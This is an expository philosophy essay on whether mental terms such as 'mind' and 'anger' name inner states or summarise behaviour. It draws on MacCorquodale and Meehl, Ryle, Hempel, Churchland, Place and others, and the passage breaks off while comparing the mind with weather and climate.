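# Is the Mind a Thing or a Collective Description of Behaviour? The Comparison with Weather, Climate and Waves

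## What it means to call the mind a collective description

Some philosophers and psychologists hold that "mind", and narrower words such as "anger" and "belief", are collective descriptions of behaviour. A collective description is a word for many acts or events taken together, not for something additional to them. The usual comparison is with climate, which is what many days of weather amount to. Most people probably assume instead that mental words name states inside a person that make the person act.

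Suppose Ann shouts at her brother and slams the kitchen door, and a neighbour remarks that she is angry. On one reading, "angry" names a state in Ann that her brother provoked and that made her shout. Since the state is separate from the shouting, Ann could have been just as angry and kept quiet, and an actor could shout the same words without being angry. On the other reading, Ann's anger is nothing more than a pattern of behaviour, which the neighbour has summed up. The pattern includes the shouting and the slammed door, but also what she will do later, such as snapping at the next person who speaks to her, or refusing if her brother asks for a lift to the station.

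Both readings fit everything the neighbour saw, so more watching through the window will not settle which is right.

### Resistance and the electron

The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) made the contrast exact in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables* by comparing electrical resistance with the electron. The resistance of a wire is voltage divided by current. If 10 volts drive 2 amperes through the wire and 20 volts drive 4, its resistance is 5 ohms, which means only that current and voltage go together in this ratio. Someone who accepted all the readings could not consistently deny that the resistance was 5 ohms. Physicists believe in electrons because of measurements too, but the claim that electrons exist goes beyond any list of measurements, so the readings could all be correct even if there were no such particle.

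The truth of the observed laws is both necessary and sufficient for the truth of a statement about resistance, but only necessary for the truth of a statement about electrons. MacCorquodale and Meehl illustrated the difference with gases. By supposing that a gas consists of tiny colliding particles, and making some simplifying assumptions, a physicist can derive the law that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. Nobody can derive the particles from that law. MacCorquodale and Meehl borrowed the phrase "surplus meaning" for what the particle theory adds. They called terms like "electron" hypothetical constructs and kept an existing name, "intervening variable", for terms like "resistance". "Summary term" is a plainer name for an intervening variable, a term whose whole meaning lies in observed relations between conditions and behaviour.

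Their main psychological example came from Clark Hull, who studied learning in rats. Hull's "habit strength" was a product of four factors:

habit strength = M(1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t the delay before it, t′ the mismatch in time between signal and response, and N the number of rewarded trials; the other letters are constants. An experimenter can measure all four variables and group the factors differently. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted fifteen equivalent sets of quantities definable from the same equation. If someone names the last bracket "cumulative reinforcement" and a critic asks whether it really exists, the critic can only be asking whether responding grows with N as it does in the equation. But if "habit strength" also means some change in the rat's nerves, the equation could fit perfectly and the claim about habit strength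 could still be false.

If "angry" is a summary term, we define it by listing the provocations that bring on anger and the changes in conduct that follow, as the behaviourist B. F. Skinner did with emotion. Using such a definition still involves a factual claim. MacCorquodale and Meehl pointed out that one can measure electric current by the silver it deposits or by the needle it deflects, and that the agreement between the two methods is a discovery about the world. Similarly, someone who uses "angry" to cover both shouting and refusing lifts is committed to the claim that the two go together, which might be false.

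People often turn a summary term into a hypothetical construct without noticing. MacCorquodale and Meehl's example was libido, which psychoanalysts introduced as a general name for sexual needs and later described as flowing, being dammed up and turning into anxiety. Saying that Ann is "bottling up" her anger is the same mistake. MacCorquodale and Meehl didn't object to hypothetical constructs as such, but they thought that claims about them should be ones that could be true of a nervous system, which has no pipes for libido to flow through.

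None of this settles which kind of term "anger" is. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose version of the distinction they cite, classed other people's minds, like molecules, as things we infer.

### Behaviour and dispositions

In *Behavioural biologists don't agree on what constitutes behaviour*, Levitis, Lidicker and Freund (2009) report that the researchers they surveyed contradicted one another, published definitions and sometimes themselves. Their proposed definition, drawn largely from the answers, covers the internally coordinated responses of whole living organisms, including inaction, to stimuli inside or outside the body. It excludes changes better understood as growth or development. By this definition, Ann's icy silence at supper is behaviour, and so is her response to a headache, although nobody else can inspect the headache. A collective description of behaviour therefore need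 not be limited to what an observer could see.

The description also has to cover more than what Ann has done so far, since people can stay angry while sitting still on a bus. The usual solution is to appeal to dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if struck, and a wire in a drawer has resistance even with no current in it. Likewise, Ann is angry on the bus in that she would snap if somebody jostled her. This makes the collective reading far more believable, but much of what the word "angry" sums up is now behaviour that never takes place. Someone may fairly ask what about Ann on the bus makes these conditional statements true.

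### The versions of the view

The strictest version of this view is logical behaviourism, which Carl Hempel and other philosophers in and around the Vienna Circle developed in the 1930s. They held that a statement about a mind means the same as some statement about behaviour and bodily states, so with enough work one could rewrite "Ann is angry" without any mental words and lose no meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people now call themselves behaviourists of any kind, though psychologists who insist on defining each variable by a measurement still work much as the behaviourists did.

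Others, most famously the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, identify mental states with dispositions but do not promise to translate them fully into descriptions of behaviour. On this view, to call Ann angry is to say that she is prone to an open-ended range of acts, which no one could list in full.

A third group, led by the psychologist Howard Rachlin, holds that a mental word describes a pattern of actual behaviour over weeks or years. An angry shout is part of that pattern in the way that one wet afternoon is part of a climate. Ryle treats anger as a readiness, which can exist at a single moment, whereas Rachlin's pattern exists only over time.

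One can also treat the mind as a useful fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* describes an instrumentalist as someone who denies that certain things exist but recommends that we keep talking about them because it is useful, much as people still talk about sunrise though they know the Earth is turning. Mental fictionalists take a similar attitude to the mind.

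The last view is eliminativism, which holds that some or all mental words refer to nothing and that science should give them up. It is easy to confuse with the others because Ryleans and eliminativists both deny that anger is a thing inside Ann, but the Rylean thinks that what the neighbour said is true.

### Churchland's case for elimination

The most influential defence of eliminativism came from the philosopher Paul Churchland, whose *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) was concerned mainly with beliefs and desires. He argued that everyday talk about them is a theory, "folk psychology", and so could be false. Everybody uses the laws of this theory, but hardly anybody states them. One such law is that if a person wants something, believes that a certain act would bring it about and is able to do that act, they will do it unless other desires or a better plan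 get in the way. On this account, mental words get their meaning from the whole network of laws, much as "mass" and "force" do in mechanics.

Churchland thought folk psychology, our everyday theory of the mind, was probably false. He argued that it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It has barely improved since Sophocles, and its scope has shrunk, since people once explained the wind by its anger. It also fits badly with neuroscience, which he expected to replace it as chemistry replaced alchemy.

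Not all of these arguments are equally strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have replied that a theory can leave much unexplained without being false. That seems right about sleep and catching fly balls, which nobody explains by beliefs anyway. Critics also dispute the charge of stagnation, pointing to psychological research that grew out of folk psychology. The poor fit with neuroscience is the more serious complaint, though it counts only against someone who expected to find beliefs in the brain.

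Eliminativism differs fundamentally from the view that the mind is a collective description, because Churchland took "belief" to be a hypothetical construct. He agreed with people who believe in inner states that the word is meant to refer to such states, but disagreed about whether they exist. If "belief" is a summary term, a brain scan cannot show that there are no beliefs, just as a discovery about copper could not show that wires have no resistance.

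Churchland objected to this kind of escape with the story of a late alchemist who is losing to the chemists and decides that being "ensouled by mercury" was only ever a name for a set of dispositions, such as to shine and to melt when heated. This makes alchemy impossible to refute but does not improve it. The story was aimed at functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, but it applies equally to anyone who redefines a word as a set of dispositions merely to protect it from refutation. A defender of collective description has to show that the dispositions a word groups do occur together and that people predict better by using it. By Churchland's account, the alchemists' vocabulary did poorly on these tests, since their control over metals owed more to craft passed from master to apprentice than to the theory. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether "angry"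 does better.

Some words fail in a milder way. "Weed" refers to real plants but is useless to a botanist, since plants count as weeds mostly because somebody does not want them. The philosopher Paul Griffiths has said something similar of "emotion". He thinks the word lumps together quick automatic reactions like fear and anger with slower, more thoughtful states like jealousy and shame, and he would keep the category of anger but drop the broader category of emotion.

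### An early statement: E. A. Singer

The American philosopher Edgar A. Singer Jr. put forward the collective view in "Mind as an Observable Object" (1911), where he wrote that mind "is not something inferred from behavior, it is behavior." According to Staddon's *Behaviorism*, John B. Watson made the word "behaviorism" famous in an article published two years later. Dennen (2022), in *Mind as an Experimental Object*, notes that the 1911 text has "consciousness" where Singer later used "mind", after finding a narrower use for "consciousness".

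Singer corrected the slogan in his next sentence, where he wrote that our belief in mind is an expectation of probable behaviour, based on behaviour already observed and open to correction by more of it. He thought a mind is defined mostly by what he called virtual behaviour, the behaviour we would expect if we tried certain experiments. Virtual behaviour is close to a disposition. One of his examples was a friend on his way to dine at his club. If Singer invites him to eat somewhere else and he accepts, the club was not his purpose. If he goes on to accept worse and worse dinners, all he wanted was to fill his stomach. The purpose is whatever stays fixed while the circumstances vary, and in this example, at least, we can find it without looking inside the friend.

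The account was collective in another way. Singer held that an observer can answer a question about what one creature senses only statistically, by studying others like it. If paramecia (single-celled animals that live in water) gather at the comfortable end of an unevenly heated trough, that average response is the evidence that any one of them senses warmth. This is reasonable for paramecia but stranger for Ann, because it implies that an observer finds out how angry she is partly by studying other people.

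The psychologist M. F. Washburn asked Singer what he would do with a thinker who sits perfectly still. He replied that one should look for very slight movements, for instance in the tongue and eyes, and for the strain of muscles holding such movements back. This keeps thought observable in principle, but it also moves the search partly inside the body, where believers in inner states had been telling him to look. Feigl records in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* that another critic, D. S. Miller, criticized Singer early on and many years later attacked Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* on the same grounds.

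### What Hume collected

David Hume is sometimes counted as an ancestor of this view, and he did think that the mind is a collection, but of perceptions rather than behaviour. In *Of personal identity*, a section of his 1739 *Treatise*, he reported that when he looked into himself he always found some particular perception, of heat or cold, love or hatred, and never a self that had them. He concluded that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions". He compared the mind to a commonwealth, which lasts while its members and even its laws change. He thought that resemblance and causation hold the perceptions together.

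On Hume's view, Ann's anger is real. It is one member of the collection, something she feels, and it can cause other thoughts and feelings. He denied that there is an unchanging Ann who owns it. Singer's position is nearly the reverse, since he collected acts and expected acts, and held that people come to recognise their own states of mind by observing how they and others behave. It is therefore possible to think that "mind" is a collective description and "anger" is not, and an argument that one is a collective description does not show that the other is. Hume relied on what he found by looking inward, whereas Singer would admit such a report only as one piece of evidence among others.

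The neighbour's remark that Ann is angry raises three questions. Does it allow any prediction that a full record of her circumstances and conduct would not? Does the word "angry" name a cause of the shout? Does it cover how the anger feels to Ann, as distinct from what it makes her do? The answers may differ. A state could cause the shout even if knowing about it would not help a neighbour who already had the full record. And a summary might let us predict everything Ann will ever do without describing how any of it feels to her.

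## Arguments from how mental words are used

The neighbour who called Ann angry learned the word as a child by hearing other people use it, and would withdraw the description on learning that Ann had been rehearsing a play. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) treated this everyday competence as evidence. Teachers, magistrates, novelists and friends already know how to tell whether someone is vain or careful. Ryle wanted to set out the rules they follow in using mental words, not to offer them new facts about minds. People can follow such rules without being able to state them, just as villagers can find their way round a parish they could not map.

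Ryle was arguing against a picture of the mind that he traced chiefly to Descartes and nicknamed "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". In this picture, anybody can watch a person's body, but only its owner can observe the mind, where hidden events cause the body's visible movements. Ryle argued that if mental words named such hidden events, nobody could have learned to apply them to anyone else. When a railway signal moves, we can infer that a lever has moved in the signal box because people have been inside signal boxes. Nobody has been inside another person's mind to check which hidden events go with sensible talk, and relying on one's own case would be like generalising about railways after seeing one signal box. Yet people can tell sensible talk from gabble and catch one another's mistakes, so they must be going by something they can all observe.

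It is hard to dispute that people go by outward signs when they use mental words. Ryle also held that these words are mostly about the signs themselves. This is a separate claim, because people can learn a word from outward signs and use it for whatever lies behind them.

### The university and the Average Taxpayer

In Ryle's best-known example, a foreigner tours Oxford or Cambridge, sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way these places are organised, but he has mistaken it for another such place. Ryle called this a category mistake, which is treating a word of one logical type as if it belonged to another. He thought Descartes's followers had made the same mistake in looking for a mind behind a person's conduct.

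Similarly, a child watches the battalions, batteries and squadrons of an army division march past and asks when the division will appear. A newcomer to cricket can see who bowls, bats and keeps wicket, but not who supplies the team spirit. John Doe can talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer but cannot say why he never meets him in the street. Ryle remarked that as long as John Doe thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will picture a ghostly man who is everywhere and nowhere.

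These examples are of different kinds. The University and the division are wholes with parts, and they exist as fully as their parts do. A university can also do things that none of its libraries or playing fields can, such as award a degree. Team spirit has no parts. Ryle described it as, roughly, the keenness with which the players carry out their tasks, and a fielder who fields keenly is not doing two things at once. The Average Taxpayer is only a way of reporting the result of a calculation. If three people pay £1,000, £2,000 and £9,000 in tax, the average taxpayer pays £4,000, although none of the three does.

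If the mind is like a university, it is real and may have powers of its own, but if it is like the Average Taxpayer, it does nothing. Ryle's view seems closest to the team-spirit example, since he wrote that to describe the workings of someone's mind is to describe how that person manages parts of his conduct. Speaks (2006), in *Ryle's behaviorist view of the mind*, instead reads him as holding that the mind is constructed out of particular mental states, as the university is out of colleges. On that reading, thoughts and fits of anger correspond to the colleges. The comparison concerns only the noun "mind", so someone who believes in inner states could accept it.

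Ryle also tested whether words were of different types by joining them and seeing whether the result was absurd. It makes sense to say that a shopper bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not that she bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. He thought it equally absurd to say that there exist both minds and bodies, because "exist" has a different sense in each case, just as "rising" does when we speak of rising tides and rising hopes. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later questioned this kind of argument, saying that numbers and navies are different enough to make listing them together odd, even if "exist" has the same sense for both.

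The philosopher and psychologist U. T. Place argued in *Ryle's Behaviorism* (1999) that the mistake in Ryle's university example is simply a failure to relate a whole to its parts. He also argued that the example is not purely about language, although Ryle supposed it was, because colleges and libraries make up the university itself, not the word "university". By 1954 Ryle was calling "category" a handy reminder with no exact use. Calling something a category mistake therefore proves little, and Ryle needed to show that particular mental words do not name hidden events.

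### Vanity, skill and belief

When we say that a man boasted to a stranger from vanity, Ryle thought, we explain the boast by how he tends to behave, not by a twinge of vanity that came first and caused it. We can say that a window broke because a stone hit it, which reports an earlier event, or because it was brittle, which reports no event but implies that such glass shatters when struck. On Ryle's account, "he boasted from vanity" works like "it was brittle". It means that he boasted on meeting the stranger and that his doing so fits a general statement about him: whenever he finds a chance of winning admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them.

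Ryle had good arguments against treating interests and traits such as vanity as feelings. If interest in symbolic logic were a recurring itch, a student would have no motive for the work he does between itches, and the more interested he was, the more the itching would distract him. If vanity were a feeling, vain people would be the first to recognise their vanity, but they are usually the last. These arguments do not, however, rule out a lasting state that is not felt but makes a person boast.

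Glass shows its brittleness in roughly one way, whereas someone who argues intelligently answers new objections, drops weak points and watches for ambiguities. Ryle therefore called intelligence a disposition that is exercised in many different ways. He denied that a hidden act of thinking must accompany what the person does to make it intelligent. A migrating bird beats its wings just like one that is merely flying south, and Place explains that calling it migrating adds something about how it is disposed to go on flying. If a hidden mental act makes a remark intelligent, something must also make the hidden act intelligent, and a further hidden act only postpones the question. A theory on which many brain processes, none of them intelligent, together produce the remark does not have this problem.

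Ryle treated belief as a tendency too. A skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin keeps to the edge, warns other people and objects if someone says it is safe. He also tends to tell himself that it is thin, imagine accidents and shudder. The disposition therefore includes what he does silently and what he feels, as well as behaviour that others can see.

Part of the evidence is grammatical. People can be in the middle of swimming but, as Ryle pointed out, nobody is "now engaged in possessing a bicycle". "Know" and "believe" are like "possess". Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that someone may have understood a word since yesterday but has not been understanding it continuously. These examples show that believing and understanding are not activities, but both could still be inner states rather than dispositions, since having a cracked rib is an inner state and not an activity either.

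Evidence from word use can also suggest that some mental words refer to inner processes. Ryle treated paying attention to one's driving as simply driving carefully, a single activity done in a certain way. In a 1954 paper, Place objected that close attention does not guarantee success. A skilled player who attends to the muscles in his arm instead of the oncoming ball will miss it. People can also watch or listen without attending to anything they themselves are doing. Place concluded that words for attention refer to something going on inside a person, which he suspected was a brain process. He still thought Ryle was right about belief, motives and intelligence.

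Ann's anger is closest to what Ryle called a mood. To call someone sulky is to say that he is liable to do, say and feel some of a large family of things, no one of which is necessary or sufficient. Ryle compared moods to states of the weather and to illnesses. Moods tend to exclude one another, as a settled drizzle excludes showers. A mood also affects everything a person does for a while, so either Ann's tone of voice or her appetite can serve as a barometer for the rest.

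Ryle called statements about dispositions "inference-tickets" to avoid suggesting that a disposition is a shadowy extra fact. If we know that John Doe reads French, we may infer that he understood the French telegram he has just read. The English philosopher Peter Geach mocked this idea in *Mental Acts* (1957), arguing that when rubber begins to lose its elasticity, something happens to the rubber, and it would be absurd to say that a ticket is about to expire. Place, who otherwise defended Ryle, agreed. A statement about a disposition may license inferences, but it does so because it is true of the thing it describes.

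### Was Ryle a behaviourist?

Ryle expected people to call his book behaviourist and thought the label would do no harm. He credited the behaviourists' methods with making philosophers suspicious of the ghost in the machine. But in the same chapter he said that the early behaviourists were mistaken, both those who took thinking to consist of certain complicated noises and movements and those who took it to be something private that science could not study.

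The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* argues that Ryle was not a behaviourist in the sense philosophers now use, meaning someone who defines mental terms by behaviour. He thought that most words change meaning with context, and he did not believe they had fixed meanings for a definition to capture. Dennett makes a similar point in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* with the example of an overdrawn bank account. His balance is a large set of dispositions on the bank's part, such as to honour his payments up to a limit, charge him interest and release notes from its machines. It is not a quantity of "anti-cash" kept in a box with his name on it, as someone might suppose. A person could know all about balances without knowing how the bank tracks them. The law requires a bank to spell out these dispositions in full, but Ryle refused to do the same for vanity or wit.

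Place called Ryle a behaviourist, but kept the British spelling to distinguish him from the Americans. The American psychologists wanted to know how to do objective research, while Ryle and Wittgenstein were interested in language. They thought mental words are mainly used to describe and explain what other people visibly do. In this sense the label fits, although Ryle admitted that some words refer to things private to one person, such as twinges, mental images and sums done in the head. Speaks notes that Ryle ended his discussion of sensations by conceding that there was much more to say about words like "hurt" and "itch".

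### "Paul has a toothache"

The logical behaviourists claimed more than Ryle did. In *Psychology in Physical Language* (1932), Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle, defended their programme of translating statements about the mind into physical terms. Hempel defended it in *The Logical Analysis of Psychology* (1935). Both started from the principle that a statement's meaning lies in the conditions that would verify it. If those conditions are all physical for a statement about Paul's mind, then the statement has a physical meaning.

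Hempel's example was "Paul has a toothache". To verify it, we might establish that Paul weeps and makes certain gestures, that he answers "I have a toothache" when someone asks what is wrong, and that he has a decayed tooth with exposed pulp. We might also find certain changes in his blood pressure and reaction times, and certain processes in his nervous system. Hempel held that the statement is short for the claim that all such tests come out positive. He compared it to saying that a watch runs well, which is a short way of describing how its hands move and does not refer to anything hidden behind that movement.

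His list covers teeth and nerves as well as behaviour. This let him answer the objection that Paul might be pretending, because a pretender would fail some of the tests. But if the statement means that every test is positive, it is false whenever one fails, even though an infected sinus can make sound teeth ache and some people with toothache do not weep.

The logic of "if" caused a further problem. Suppose we define "Ann is angry" by a test:

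Ann is angry = if somebody jostles Ann, she snaps.

In the standard logic that Carnap used, a statement of the form "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. By this definition, then, anyone whom nobody jostles is angry. Carnap noticed the problem with "soluble in water", which on such a definition would apply to a wooden match that someone had burnt without ever putting it in water. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37) he moved the condition outside:

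If somebody jostles Ann, then she is angry if and only if she snaps.

This avoids the absurd result, but it leaves open whether Ann is angry when nobody jostles her. "Angry" now has only a partial meaning, which further tests can extend, and we cannot always replace it with physical words. Carnap accepted this, and Hempel later gave up strict translation too. Ryle used a different kind of conditional, about what Ann would do if somebody were to jostle her. In 1957 Geach complained that logicians had no adequate theory of such conditionals. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis had produced systematic theories by 1973, though Place still considered the problem open in 1999.

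### Beliefs and desires

Even with a better logic of "if", the translations would face the objection that Geach and the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised in 1957. Ryle had written that a gardener who expects rain leaves his watering can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and plants out more seedlings. Geach replied that he does so only if he wants the garden to flourish. A gardener who wants to ruin it might behave differently. Geach also gave the example of Samuel Johnson, who did penance by standing bareheaded in Uttoxeter market-place. If Johnson did this because he expected a shower, an onlooker could not have recognised that expectation from his behaviour without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

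What a desire makes people do depends in turn on what they believe. If we define "he expects rain" as "he leaves the can in the shed if he wants the flowers to live", we then have to define "he wants the flowers to live", perhaps as "he waters them if he does not expect rain", which uses the expectation we were trying to define. Chisholm found the same difficulty with expectations. If Jones expects to meet his aunt at the station, we might say that meeting her would satisfy him. But he might meet her and take her for someone else, so the definition has to add that he recognises her, and "recognises" is another mental word. Ryle's own formula for vanity also contains a mental word, since it says that the vain man does whatever he *thinks* will win admiration. Similarly, whether Ann slams the door when she is angry may depend on whether she believes that the baby is asleep.

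Place replied on Ryle's behalf that science has many pairs like this. To predict the current in a wire we need to know both the voltage and the resistance, yet physicists do not conclude that these are ghostly quantities. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the objection shows that beliefs are not dispositions. But it does not defend Hempel's view, because an experimenter can set the voltage without first knowing the resistance, whereas nobody can set a gardener's desires without relying on what he believes. Observers have to work out both together, which they can often do by varying the circumstances, as Singer did with his friend's dinners. A gardener who leaves the can in the shed but waters the beds in every dry week probably wants the flowers to live.

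David Lewis found a way to remove all the mental words at once. We write down everything that common sense tells us about how beliefs, desires and circumstances combine to produce behaviour, and then put a letter in place of each mental term. For the gardener the result would begin like this:

There are states x and y such that anyone in both leaves the watering can in the shed, anyone in y but not x fetches it, and so on.

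Here x replaces "expects rain" and y replaces "wants the flowers to live". The full version would have many more letters and clauses. The definition contains no mental words, so it avoids the circularity. But it implies that such states exist, which a mere summary of behaviour would not. Lewis took them to be brain states. A follower of Ryle could take them to be dispositions of the whole person, and the definition is compatible with both views.

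The circularity objection is less of a problem for Ryle than for Hempel, because Ryle never promised to remove mental words. If he aimed only to show that "expects rain" does not name a hidden event, he could explain it using "wants". He would then have to explain "wants" in the same way, and could never give a full description of the gardener in purely behavioural terms. The objection therefore defeats the claim that mental statements *mean* the same as statements about behaviour, but not the weaker claim that a whole set of beliefs and desires describes a pattern in what a person does and would do.

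### The noun "mind"

Most of these arguments concern verbs and adjectives. *The Concept 'Mind'* (*Philosophy*, 1986) begins by remarking that books like Ryle's discuss thinking, willing and remembering but contain surprisingly little about minds. In *The ontological commitments of common sense psychology*, Place (1974) examined common idioms to find out whether using the noun commits speakers to a mind that could exist apart from the body. To bear something in mind is to remember it, a person whose mind wanders is one whose attention wanders, and someone with a fine mind is very intelligent. Each idiom can be paraphrased without the noun and keep its meaning. People don't take the idioms literally either, since nobody thinks the mind's eye has to be open to see a face. English speakers also assign thoughts and feelings to the head and the heart, which would support a quite different theory.

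However, as the American philosopher William Alston pointed out in the 1950s, if one sentence paraphrases another, the reverse is also true. If "he bore it in mind" and "he remembered it" mean the same, this alone does not show which is the better guide to what exists. Place's remark about the mind's eye is stronger evidence, because it shows that speakers reject the idiom's literal implications. Still, Place's paraphrases remove "mind" but keep "remember" and "attention", and he took attention to be an inner process.

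The word "have" is also a poor guide to whether the mind is a thing. In the philosophical dialogue *On the Nature of the Mind*, the characters note that people say they have a mind and a body, and ask who the owner is. It cannot be the mind, because an owner is not identical with what she owns. People also say that someone has a soul and that someone is a gentle soul. Taken literally, these phrases imply a self that both owns a soul and is one.

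Place also considered the word "I". Kant had argued that the "I" that thinks must be different from anything it thinks about. Place replied that a man conscious of watching himself shave himself would then need four selves, and that it is simpler to say all the pronouns refer to one man. Descartes had argued that he must be distinct from his body because he could suppose his body to be an illusion, but not himself. Place thought this unanswerable if one considers only one's own point of view. But when Descartes says "I am thinking", he states the same fact as a passer-by who sees him through the window and says "Descartes is thinking", and the passer-by is talking about a man with a body. This reply depends on Wittgenstein's argument that words can have meaning only if they are anchored in a world speakers share. Someone who rejects that premise can keep Descartes's conclusion.

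### A useful fiction

Place thought that no one takes the idioms very literally. The philosopher Adam Toon agrees, and in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023) he argues that ordinary talk about the mind rests on the metaphor of an inner world where we keep our beliefs, desires and fears. Ryle blamed philosophers for this picture, but Toon finds it in everyday speech and thinks that Descartes's error was to take it literally. In Toon's view, there is no inner world, but the idea of one is a useful fiction that we cannot avoid.

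Toon's account comes close to the view that mental words are collective descriptions. But for a Rylean, "Ann believes that her brother is lying" is literally true if she has the right dispositions. For Toon, the sentence describes Ann as if she had a certain item stored inside her, and it is valuable for what it helps us understand about her.

Joe Gough (2025), in *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia*, agrees with Toon that there is no such thing as a mind, but thinks we can do without the story that there is one and should stop telling it. In his view people do think, feel and want things, and did so long before anyone grouped these states as contents of a mind. Following the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, he points to the *Iliad*, where a warrior's *thumos* (roughly, his spirit) urges him to fight, his *phrenes* (somewhere around the lungs) hold emotional thoughts and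 his *noos* has insights. Homer's *psyche* survives death but does no thinking, and he has no word for "mind". Aristotle's *psyche* covers digestion and growth as well as perception and reason. Fluent speakers of both Croatian and English disagree about which of two Croatian words translates "mind". The nearest notion among the Ilongot people of the Philippines includes fertility and health.

Homer's heroes did have thoughts and feelings inside them, and Gough considers whether this counts as an inner world. He replies that they had many inner places, none of which held everything. In early Chinese texts, calling a feeling "inner" described how private or important it was, much as English speakers talk of their innermost feelings. This is evidence against Toon's claim that the metaphor of a single inner room is unavoidable. It is weaker evidence against the existence of minds, because people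 can lack a word for something that exists. Gough's main reason for giving up the word "mind" is that he thinks the metaphor does harm by distorting how people understand themselves, those with psychiatric illnesses, and animals.

He accepts that none of this directly affects Toon's account of particular states such as beliefs. Most explanations of behaviour refer to states of this kind. The neighbour said only that Ann was angry, and could stop using the noun "mind" and lose almost nothing.

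### What grammar leaves open

Both sides can appeal to ordinary speech. A character in *On the Nature of the Mind* says that joys and sorrows show in behaviour but are not behaviour, and people do talk this way. They say that Ann's shout showed her anger, or that she managed to hide it. A Rylean can answer that a vase also shows its fragility by breaking, even though fragility is not the same as breaking.

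Ryle and Place argue convincingly that the noun "mind" is no evidence for a hidden object, since nouns like "the Average Taxpayer" are useful without naming anyone. But the way we use the word doesn't show that there is no such object either. The Australian philosopher Brian Medlin, whose criticism Place endorses, accused Ryle of confusing questions about concepts with questions about what exists. The things we pick out with a word may share important features that play no part in how we pick them out. People could always recognise lightning without a theory of electric charge, but lightning is a movement of electric charges. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about diseases in 1963. Doctors identified polio by its symptoms before they knew its cause, yet the word did not simply mean the symptoms, and the cause turned out to be a virus. Ryle's comparison of moods with illnesses therefore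 helps him less than he thought. Indigestion may not consist of any one pain or episode, but a doctor can still look for what is wrong with the stomach.

Ryle wrote that we know perfectly well that John Doe scowled and slammed the door because somebody had insulted him. This is a real explanation, and nothing in the way people talk suggests that it is incomplete. But if John's sister received the same insult and laughed, there must be some difference between them that the insult does not explain. "He is touchy and she is not" describes that difference correctly. Studying the word "touchy" cannot show whether the difference consists in anything more than how each of them tends to respond.

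## What weather, climate and waves are, and what each comparison implies

If John's touchiness is nothing more than how he tends to respond, there should be other words that are true and useful without naming an additional thing. Weather, climate and waves are the usual candidates, but the three comparisons have quite different implications. For instance, a wave can flatten a house, unlike an average such as climate.

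Some comparisons are also closer than others. The American psychologist William Revelle, in *Emotions are to Personality as Weather is to Climate*, points out that pendulums, springs and some electrical circuits obey the same equation, so anyone who understands one of them can predict the others. He applies the same equation to anxiety, which a shock sets off and which then dies down like the swing of a pendulum. Comparisons of the mind with weather are usually looser, since nobody has one equation that describes both rain and bad moods. They can show that a word like "angry" need not name a separate thing, but they can't show that it fails to name one.

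| | What the word covers | Can it cause anything? | Ann's anger, if it is like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | The state of the air at one time and place | Yes, through its wind, rain and heat | The general state of what she is doing and feeling this evening |
| Climate | Statistics of weather, usually over 30 years | Not as an average | A fact about how often she shouts, which cannot make her shout |
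| Wave | A disturbance that travels through water | Yes, it can flood a town | A pattern in something else, such as her conduct or her brain |
| Storm | A process that continues while new air passes through it | Yes, it can wreck a harbour | A process that keeps going and has effects, but is not separate from what it consists of |

### Weather

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a certain time, according to *Philosophy of Climate Science Part I* (Frigg, Thompson and Werndl, 2015). A weather report for one place gives the temperature, air pressure, humidity, wind, cloud, visibility and rain. Someone who knows all seven already knows the weather there, and would be confused to ask for it as an eighth item.

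Ryle chose this comparison for moods. He wrote that boredom "is like the morning's weather", rather than like a gust, a shower or the temperature. A bored person yawns, talks with stilted politeness and feels limp, and the boredom is the character of the whole rather than any one of these. Ryle also compared a mood to the motion of a ship. The entire ship rolls, so it would be silly to search the cabins for the roll. The neighbour would make a similar mistake if he asked which of Ann's acts was the anger.

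Weather has effects, such as when fog delays flights or hail ruins crops, but it does not cause the things it consists of. It makes little sense to say that drizzle fell because of the drizzly weather, unless the speaker means the weather a few hours earlier. Similarly, if Ann's anger is the general state of what she does and feels this evening, her shout is part of the anger, not an effect of it. Her anger at six o'clock could still help cause her anger at seven.

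Ryle's remark that any one of a person's doings can serve as a barometer for the others supports his view less than it seems to. A barometer measures air pressure, and falling pressure is a sign of wind and rain because differences in pressure set air moving, and air that flows into a region of low pressure rises and forms cloud. One part of the weather is a guide to the rest because physical processes connect them. So if Ann's tone of voice is a guide to her appetite, we should ask what connects those. The quarrel with her brother started both, but it may have ended hours ago, so it may not explain what connects them now.

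The comparison also can't account for what Ann says about herself. Ryle observed that when someone groans "I feel depressed", we may doubt his sincerity, but we don't ask for evidence or question how carefully he has observed himself. In Ryle's view, the groan is one of the things that depression disposes people to do, and also the best sign of it that others have. Weather has no equivalent, because the people who report rain are not part of the weather.

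### Climate

The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines climate in two ways. In the narrow sense, climate is average weather or, more rigorously, "the statistical description in terms of the mean and variability of relevant quantities" such as temperature, rainfall and wind. The period can range from months to millions of years, but the World Meteorological Organization's standard is 30 years. In the wider sense, climate is the state of the whole climate system, which includes the oceans and ice as well as the air.

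London's figures illustrate the narrow sense. Between 1991 and 2020, the average daily high at Heathrow, in west London, was about 24 °C in July and about 8 °C in January. About 615 mm of rain fell in an average year. Individual days can be far from the average, and on 19 July 2022 Heathrow reached 40.2 °C.

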